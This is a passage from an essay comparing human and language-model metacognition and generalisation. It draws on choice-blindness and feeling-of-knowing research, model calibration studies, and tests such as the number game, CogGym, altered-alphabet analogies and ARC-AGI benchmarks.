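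Most people then gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Independent judges found these reasons as confident, detailed and emotional as reasons for real choices. Some people cited features that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others described the face they had chosen, so part of the original decision had survived. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

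If participants really did not notice, this is strong evidence for Hinton's view. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) doubt that participants failed to notice. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, which swapped eight choices for each person. Participants reported 185 of the 328 swaps (56%) at the time. When they were later shown all the pairs and asked which had been swapped, they identified enough of the others to bring the total to 92%. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened on swapped trials they did not report.

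The new experiment used eight swaps instead of three, which gave people more chances to become suspicious, and it didn't use a card trick. These design changes explain some of the difference from the 2005 results. But only 10 of the 41 people reported the first swap, while 31 picked it out later, so not reporting a swap was weak evidence that someone had missed it.

Ten people reported no swaps during the experiment but later identified an average of 6.7 of their eight swaps. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight of the ten said they had given reasons for choosing them. One of them exclaimed at the first two swaps and then explained the choices anyway. These people gave fluent false accounts while knowing that something was wrong, because the question assumed that they had chosen the picture. Their behavior is less like answering without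 the necessary knowledge than like that of the models in Jung and Gonen's tests that went along with a question's presupposition.

### How people notice that they don't know

The main reply to Hinton is that people usually notice when they lack an answer. In 1981 the psychologists Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey studied how quickly people say "don't know". Many of these answers were fast, although they should be slow if people search their whole memory before giving up.

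Glucksberg and McCloskey proposed that people decide whether they can answer a question in two stages. People first search memory quickly for anything relevant, and if they find nothing, they say "don't know" at once. If they find something, they examine it to see whether it settles the question, which takes longer and may still end in "don't know". To test this, the researchers had people memorise sentences, some of which stated that a fact was unknown, such as whether John had a chair. People were slower to answer "don't know" about these facts than about combinations they had learned nothing about. On the two-stage account, they were slower because the first search found the memorised sentence, which they then had to examine.

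Klin, Guzmán and Levine (1997), in *Knowing That You Don't Know*, extended this work to stories in six experiments. Although "don't know" answers can be quick, *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* notes that some studies find decisions about missing memories to be slower than others. It also explains that to conclude "I don't know this" from "nothing comes to mind", a person needs a fairly accurate idea of what they would remember. A man who was asked whether he had ever shaken hands with Richard Nixon was sure he had not, because he would have remembered it. He could not rule out a handshake with a stranger in the same way, because he might have forgotten it.

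People can also judge what they might retrieve later. In 1965 Joseph Hart asked people general-knowledge questions. When they couldn't answer, he asked whether they would recognise the right answer, then gave them a multiple-choice test. They did better on the questions where they had expected to recognise the answer. Psychologists call this sense the feeling of knowing. *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984) defines it as a prediction about later memory for items a person has failed to recall.

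*Three-year-old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments* reports that three-year-olds can admit ignorance if the question is put in the right way. The researchers gave credit when a child guessed "Maybe the lion" and then said "No" when asked whether they knew. Here, too, the first answer can be a guess that the child admits to only when asked.

### A feeling based on what comes to mind

In 1993 Asher Koriat argued that the feeling of knowing an answer comes from starting to search memory for it. People judge by how much comes to mind and how easily, whether or not it is right. On his account, they cannot directly detect that the answer is in memory before retrieving it.

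Koriat tested this with meaningless strings of letters. People memorised a string, recalled as many of its letters as they could, and rated how likely they were to recognise the whole string. If c is the number of correct letters recalled and w the number of wrong ones, their feeling of knowing rose with the total:

c + w

People's feeling of knowing did not rise only with the number of correct letters they recalled, as it should if they could tell which letters were right. The feeling was still useful, because most of the letters they recalled were correct. If someone recalls nine correct facts about a subject for every wrong one, the total number recalled is a good measure of their knowledge. On an unfamiliar subject, most of what comes to mind may be wrong, and the same feeling will mislead them. Koriat's account therefore predicts that the feeling becomes a less reliable check as subjects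 become less familiar.

Ease of recall can also mislead people about their own memory even when they recall the right answer. *The Mismeasure of Memory* (Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz, 1998) reports three experiments in which people predicted how well they would remember something later. The researchers chose conditions in which easy retrieval was a sign of worse recall later, and people predicted poorly because they relied on ease.

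The Karpathy error in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for a familiar name turned off the refusal to answer, has the same basic form. Knowing a lot about a person usually means being able to answer a question about them, and the error occurs when it doesn't. The easy geography quiz had a similar effect on people, who relied on a general sense of expertise instead of knowledge of the particular town.

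But Koriat's account concerns what people retrieve when they search, whereas Claude's features responded to the name. The closer human parallel is cue familiarity, the sense of recognizing something in the question. In seven experiments, psychologists asked participants to rate the pleasantness of half of the cues before a memory test. Seeing a cue earlier changed both participants' feeling of knowing and how often they answered "don't know".

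People and models also differ when they learn new facts. On Koriat's account, a person who learns a fact has more to retrieve, so the feeling of knowing should rise without separate practice. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained seven open models on new facts and measured how well each model's yes-or-no judgement of whether it could answer a question matched whether it did. Accuracy rose in all seven, but the judgements got worse in six, mostly by a little. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while the AUROC of its judgements fell from 0.74 to 0.52, close to chance.

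Further training on the judgements raised Qwen2.5-3B's AUROC to 0.79 and kept nearly all of the gain in accuracy. So the model could judge its new knowledge, but only after it was trained to do so. Fu and colleagues also found that the signal for this judgement was strongest about two-thirds of the way through the network, whereas earlier work had located the recall of facts about a third of the way through. A judgement that comes after recall is compatible with Koriat's account, although Fu and colleagues say their method does not test whether models work as he described.

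### Comparing confidence in people and models

When a word is on the tip of a person's tongue, they can't say it but often know its first letter and can reject wrong suggestions. Calderon and colleagues see a possible parallel in models that store facts they can't recall directly. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this state in six open Qwen and Llama models. They gave the models 21 attempts to produce the word for each of 1,503 English and 903 Chinese definitions. The models never produced the right word for 15 to 29% of the English definitions and 57 to 72% of the Chinese ones.

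The models could still pick out most of the missing words from four options. A model can pass such a test by working out which option fits, so Xia and colleagues also supplied the first letter of the English words and asked again. The hint raised the rate of correct answers by 50 percentage points compared with trying again without it. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times when the right word was "unilateralism". When told that the word began with *u*, it was right in all 20 samples.

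A person in this position would normally pause and say that the word was on the tip of their tongue. Qwen was given the option of reporting that state but answered "isolationism" again. When the researchers rejected its answer and offered the same options, it replied that it did not know the word. Across the models, stated confidence distinguished failures from successes no better than chance, but signals calculated from inside the models did distinguish them, and two of these signals were available before the model wrote anything.

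Xia and colleagues compared the models with earlier findings on people rather than testing people on the same definitions. In one earlier study, people who couldn't recall the answer to a general-knowledge question picked it from four options only 33.7% of the time, against the 25% expected from guessing. The models therefore had more partial knowledge of the answers they missed than people typically do, though naming a word from its definition is a different task from answering trivia. The models tested are also much weaker than the best models of 2026.

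In 2025 Trent Cash and colleagues directly compared people with four chatbots. They asked both for confidence judgements about American football results, Oscar winners, trivia, university life and a game of identifying drawings. People and chatbots were overconfident to a similar degree, and the chatbots' judgements were slightly more accurate overall. The clearest difference was that people used their experience of the task to adjust their estimates afterwards, while the chatbots, especially ChatGPT and Gemini, often did not.

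A model's judgement of its own ability can change as it works, but this change may differ from the one seen in people. Fu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write solutions to mathematics problems and asked it at various points whether it could solve the problem. The more it had written, the closer its answers came to a firm yes or a firm no. They measured how well these answers matched the model's final judgement of its own ability, which can be firm but wrong. By contrast, people who wrote out how a zipper works rightly became less sure of themselves.

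Readers add to the problem. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated how often a model was right when they saw its usual explanations, and that longer explanations made people more confident but were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence reduced the overestimation. Unsure people often hesitate, but a chatbot's text gives no such sign of doubt unless the model is trained to include one.

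### A difference in kind or in reliability

Human errors would differ in kind from models' errors only if people had a check on their own knowledge that models lack, or one that works on a different principle. The evidence that models lack such a check is weak, since they have internal signals that separate what they can answer from what they can't, and some models use these signals to abstain. The claim that the human check works on a different principle is not well supported either. Koriat's account and the cue experiments suggest that people also judge their knowledge from indirect signs, which can mislead them when they recognize something but don't know the particular fact.

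People and models do differ in how often the check changes the answer. Healthy adults commonly say "don't know" when they lack a fact, whereas many models have to be trained to do so, and even then a familiar name or a leading question can still lead them to guess. The gap is much smaller for explanations, where people also mistake familiarity for understanding. The gap also varies between models, since some current ones decline most questions they can't answer and others guess at half of them.

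The best remaining argument for a difference in kind is that people seem to update their check as they learn and as they see how well they are doing. Fu and colleagues' models needed separate training to update the check after learning, and Cash's chatbots often failed to update it after seeing how well they had done. But Fu and colleagues' models regained good judgement with that training, so the present evidence favours a difference in how reliably the check works and keeps up with what the model knows.

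## People and models tested on the same unfamiliar tasks

Most comparisons between people and models so far have used separate experiments with different questions. A stricter test gives both groups the same problems, so researchers can compare which wrong answers each gives as well as how many.

### The number game with a language model

In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) used Tenenbaum's number game. They took 255 sets of one to four accepted numbers from a public dataset of human answers, in which at least nine people had answered yes or no to each question. They gave the same sets to o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, and asked about every number from 1 to 100, ten times each.

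After seeing a single number, people accepted some numbers close to it and some that shared a property with it, such as being a multiple of 5. The model mostly accepted only the number it had seen. After seeing 10 and 3, people gradually became less likely to accept numbers as their distance from those two increased, but the model did not show this pattern. After seeing 70 and 15, both people and the model found a rule.

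Bazigaran and Sohn then compared both sets of answers with versions of Tenenbaum's Bayesian model. The table shows how far each version's predictions were from the answers, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

| Version of the Bayesian model | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Equal prior weight on rules and on ranges | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Weight on rules adjusted to fit the answers | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Ignores how many numbers a rule covers | 0.33 | 0.65 |
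| Uses only the single most probable rule | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Ignores priors and uses only the rule with the highest likelihood | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The last version fits o1-mini best and explains why the model did not generalise from one number. A range that contains only 15 gives the example 15 a likelihood of 1, while "multiples of 5" covers 20 numbers and gives it 1/20. A learner that ignores priors therefore picks that range. When 70 is added as a second example, the narrowest range containing both covers 56 numbers, so the learner picks "multiples of 5" instead.

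The contrast is less sharp than it sounds. The best-fitting weight on rules was 1 for o1-mini but also 0.9 for people, so people leaned heavily on rules too. With four examples, o1-mini's answers were about as close to the Bayesian model as people's were. And a refusal to generalise from one number is not an error, because nothing in the question shows what the program accepts. (The results for people also give the size principle less support than Tenenbaum's did, since the version that ignores size fitted them nearly as well as the best one.)

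GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B generalised less well and less systematically than o1-mini. All four models are now old, but a later study used the same human answers to test newer ones.

### Fifteen, thirty-nine, thirty-five

In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted 258 psychology experiments from 100 papers into a common format and gave them to 50 models, with instructions and answer options that closely matched those given to people. In one item from the number game, a program has produced 15, 39 and 35, and the question is whether 41 is likely to come next. Two of the 11 people answered yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered yes in all ten runs, giving the reason that all the numbers are odd.

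This agrees with Bazigaran and Sohn's finding that models prefer mathematical rules to nearness, but it fits their explanation less well. There are 50 odd numbers up to 100, but only 25 numbers from 15 to 39, so the three examples are 2³, or 8, times as likely under the range as under the odd-number rule. A learner that used likelihood alone would choose the range and reject 41. A narrower arithmetic rule would also exclude 41, since 15, 35 and 39 are each one less than a multiple of 4 and 41 is one more. The newer models seem to have chosen the rule that is easiest to state, which suggests a strong prior rather than none. The item also doesn't show what models do after a single number.

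Wu and colleagues chose the item because the models disagreed with a clear human majority, and they call such cases illustrative rather than representative. They interpret the human answers as hedging between "odd numbers" and "numbers in the teens and thirties". But the group's answers could look like hedging even if no individual was unsure. Each person answered yes or no, so two people who were sure of "odd" and nine who were sure of a range would produce the same 18%.

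Running one model repeatedly also doesn't reproduce how much people's answers vary. Across the experiments, repeated answers from Claude Opus varied only 10% as much as different people's answers, and those from GPT-5.2 varied 72% as much. When Wu and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate how a group of people would answer, its estimate came much closer to the real spread than its own repeated answers did.

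### Other cases where models and people part

One of the image experiments in CogGym has a right answer. People see an object under a cloth and choose which of two uncovered objects it is. Of 29 people, 97% correctly chose a bicycle. Gemini and GPT-5.2 chose a table every time, and Claude Opus did so in nine of ten runs. Gemini's explanation was that the cloth outlined a flat surface with four legs, which "perfectly matches the structure of the table". People solve the task by thinking about how cloth settles on a shape, while the models described the outline as if it were the object. The models' answers are fluent but wrong in the sense used in the earlier sections.

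In another item, Fred says that his new laptop cost $51. People doubted that he meant it literally, so they assigned only about 19% probability to $51 and spread the rest over prices such as $500 and $1,000. Gemini assigned 100% to $51, a literal reading that is hardly illogical but ignores what people know about laptops.

Across all the text experiments, the best model's average answers matched people's with an R² of 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. Wu and colleagues estimate that a second group of people would score 0.93. Noise in the original data can't explain the whole gap. When 521 new participants repeated 15 of the experiments, their average answers matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini.

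These figures measure how similar models and people are, not how accurate they are, because most of the experiments ask for judgements, such as how much someone is to blame. In the 11 experiments whose papers reported accuracy, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Models can therefore be about as accurate as people overall but get different items wrong.

### Analogies in an altered alphabet

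Letter-string analogies are a simple test of whether someone can find a rule and apply it to a new case. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, then *i j k l* should change to *i j k m*. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of the analogies tested, including letter-string analogies.

Such puzzles were common in print long before GPT-3, and everyone knows the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell therefore changed the alphabet in 2024 and gave the new puzzles to people and to three GPT models. Here is an item of this kind, in which *e* and *m* have traded places:

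```
Alphabet:  a b c d m f g h i j k l e n o p q r s t u v w x y z

p q r s  changes to  p q r t
i j k l  changes to  ?
```

The letter after *l* is now *e*, so the answer is *i j k e*. A solver who falls back on the ordinary alphabet writes *i j k m* instead, and one who thinks the rule is "change the last letter to *t*" writes *i j k t*. Lewis and Mitchell found that people did well on the altered puzzles, but the models' accuracy fell sharply. Models showed a similar drop in base-nine addition, but those tests didn't include people for comparison.

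Webb and his colleagues replied that the altered puzzles also test counting. To find which letter follows another in an unfamiliar order, a solver has to keep track of positions in a list, which language models were known to do badly. When Webb and his colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code to look up positions, it solved the altered puzzles about as well as people. The code did not supply the analogy, so GPT-4 must have worked out the rule itself.

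That is a good reply to the claim that models can't reason by analogy at all. But Lewis and Mitchell had found that the models could usually name the next letter in an altered alphabet when asked directly. This suggests that the models could look up letters and apply the rule separately, but failed when they had to do both at once. People can do both without writing a program. The dispute is partly about what to call the failure, since both sides accept that GPT-4 without code did worse than people. It also concerns models from 2023 and earlier, and by late 2024 most of the drop in performance on rare rules had disappeared in o1.

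### Nouns from invented adjectives

In all the tasks so far, a model that relied on stored examples would tend to go wrong. In some language tasks, both methods give acceptable answers, and Valentin Hofmann and colleagues used one in 2025 to test which method a model follows. English forms nouns from adjectives by adding *-ness* or *-ity*. Adjectives in *-ish* nearly always take *-ness* (*selfishness*) and those in *-able* usually take *-ity* (*availability*), but those in *-ive* and *-ous* can take either.

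The researchers made up adjectives such as "friquish" and "cormasive" and tested which noun GPT-J selected for each. They used this older open model because its training text is public. They then trained two simpler programs on the same words, one that learned general rules about endings and one that compared each new word with similar known words.

The two programs predicted GPT-J's choices equally well for the regular endings, but the program that compared words did much better for *-ive* and *-ous*. GPT-J's choices also depended on how often individual words had occurred in training, even for the regular endings, where frequency wouldn't matter if the model were following a rule.

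People also seem to use analogy here, but Hofmann and colleagues found that they weigh known words differently from GPT-J. People appear to draw on a mental dictionary with one entry per word, however common the word is. GPT-J in effect counted every occurrence, so frequent words influenced its handling of a new word more than rare words did. The resulting nouns are mostly the same, and a form like "cormasiveness" is not a hallucination. But if models also give extra weight to repeated examples in other tasks, that would help explain why they tend toward the common version of a problem.

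### ARC puzzles

Each of Chollet's ARC puzzles, first published in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out what turns the first grid of each pair into the second and do the same to a new grid. The grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns. This example is much simpler than a real one, with digits for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

```
Example 1            Example 2            New grid

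3 0 0     0 0 0      0 0 2     0 0 0      5 0 1
0 0 0  →  0 0 0      0 4 0  →  0 0 0      0 0 0  →  ?
0 0 0     3 0 0      0 0 0     0 4 2      5 0 0
```

The coloured cells fall to the bottom of the grid. The first example would also fit flipping the grid upside down, but the second rules this out, because a flip would leave the 4 where it was. The answer therefore has an empty top row, then 5 0 0, then 5 0 1. No example shows one cell landing on another, but people expect objects to stack.

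*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) states that the puzzles need only basic ideas of this kind, which children usually have by the age of four, and that every puzzle follows a different logic. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the hidden puzzles of the first version, ARC-AGI-1. For ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two people solved each puzzle in the final set.

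The table shows how scores on ARC-AGI-2 have changed. The competition entries ran on hidden puzzles without internet access, and the scores in the other two rows come from a separate set of puzzles.

| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Best competition entry, 2025 | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, late 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with a program that refines its answers, late 2025 | 54% | $31 |
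| Best competition entry, December 2026 | 91% | about $0.42 at most |

In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports the newest result, by Yi-Chia Chen, and adds that four teams passed 85%. The cost is an upper limit based on the competition's budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, listed on ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*.

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and replaces the grids with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the goal and how the game works by trying things. At launch, the best models scored below 1%, according to IntuitionLabs, although people could solve every game. Faisal reports that by December, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 81.2% on the standard setup, and GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup that let it keep its earlier reasoning.

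| Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the September runs cost about $26,000 and $19,000 for the whole set of games. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, so it was not just trying everything until something worked.

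### General skill or practice with the format

The rise on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence of general skill, because a player who only knew the ARC grids would have little idea what to do in a game without instructions. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to plan moves. Chollet has long criticized claims about machine intelligence, but he and his colleagues had already granted in January that reasoning models show "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve really new problems.

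The other reading is that developers have trained their systems towards this type of puzzle. Chollet and colleagues argue that models reason well only where their training covers the subject, and that this makes a new kind of overfitting possible. A model can benefit from training on thousands of similar puzzles without having seen the hidden ones. The summary *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025) gives evidence of such training, reporting that models used the right ARC colours for the digits although nobody had told them the code. The winning 2025 entry relied heavily on artificial practice puzzles.

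Results from small networks also show that a fair score on these grids doesn't require broad ability. A network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 36% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, more than Gemini 3 Pro had scored a year before. Nobody would expect that network to hold a conversation or prove a theorem.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how a top entry works. On the ARC-AGI-2 grids, several copies of an open model write programs, test them and pass them to another copy for revision. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, each copy keeps files of confirmed and rejected rules. The system scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3, which Frieder attributes to many separate design choices. Much of that is engineering for the contest. But the model did not train on the test games, and a sensible person would also guess a rule, test it and note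 the result.

Both readings can be true, since people also get better at a kind of puzzle by practising it. But they lead to different predictions about what happens when the format changes. When the format changed to games in March 2026, scores fell almost to zero, as expected under the practice reading, though the test setup caused part of the fall. Within six months a general-purpose model scored almost perfectly, which is hard to explain by practice with grids. ARC Prize plans to change the format again in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

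In an ARC puzzle, the solver can also test a guessed rule on the examples and discard it if it fails. Most unfamiliar questions, such as one about an obscure acronym, contain nothing to check a guess against. High ARC scores are therefore weak evidence that a model will avoid making up facts.

### What makes a comparison fair

Results can depend on the form of the input. People see ARC puzzles as coloured pictures, while models usually get rows of digits. A person who had to find a shape in 900 digits would do badly, and a model that gets a picture may misread it before any reasoning starts. In the CogGym experiments with the most reliable human data, Grok 4.3 was the best model on text, with an R² of 0.60, but its R² on images was only 0.19. The failure on the bicycle under the cloth may therefore come as much from misreading the image as from poor reasoning.

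Memory matters just as much. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. Constantin's (2026) headline about GPT-6 Astra's later score, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, seems too strong, since the harness (the software around the model) preserved the model's own reasoning and did not supply the solutions. Human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the setup with memory is arguably fairer for comparing models with people. The standard setup is more useful for comparing companies, because they all use the same one.

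It is harder to judge whether letting a model run code is fair, because that depends on what the test is for. Most people solve problems with altered alphabets using at most a pencil, while GPT-4 needed a program to match them. If the aim is to find out whether an assistant will get the answer right, the test should allow every tool the assistant normally has. A test of whether a model generalises as people do has to give both groups the same tools, or at least report both results, as ARC Prize does.

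Equalising prior practice between people and models is difficult. The ARC-AGI-2 testers had no training, while developers can train models on the public puzzles. Models may also have been trained on the published experiments. To test for this, Wu and colleagues showed models the materials of 175 experiments and asked which paper they came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 17%, but it did not match people significantly better on experiments whose titles it came closer to naming. A model could still have learned a type of puzzle from other sources.

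Few of these studies put people and models under the same time pressure. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and the slower Deep Think version used 138,000, and both solved it. The number-game prompt asked for a direct yes or no. CogGym leaves out response times, so its results can't show whether people and models would become more alike if both had to answer immediately.

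Finally, "people" can mean the average person or the best one. Humans are said to solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 because the organisers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. The figure would be 100% however badly the typical tester did. A system that scores 91% may be well ahead of the average person and still fail on puzzles that two ordinary people could solve. The comparison of moves in ARC-AGI-3 is clearer because it uses the median. In the number game, a smooth curve averaged from nine people's answers may not describe any of them.
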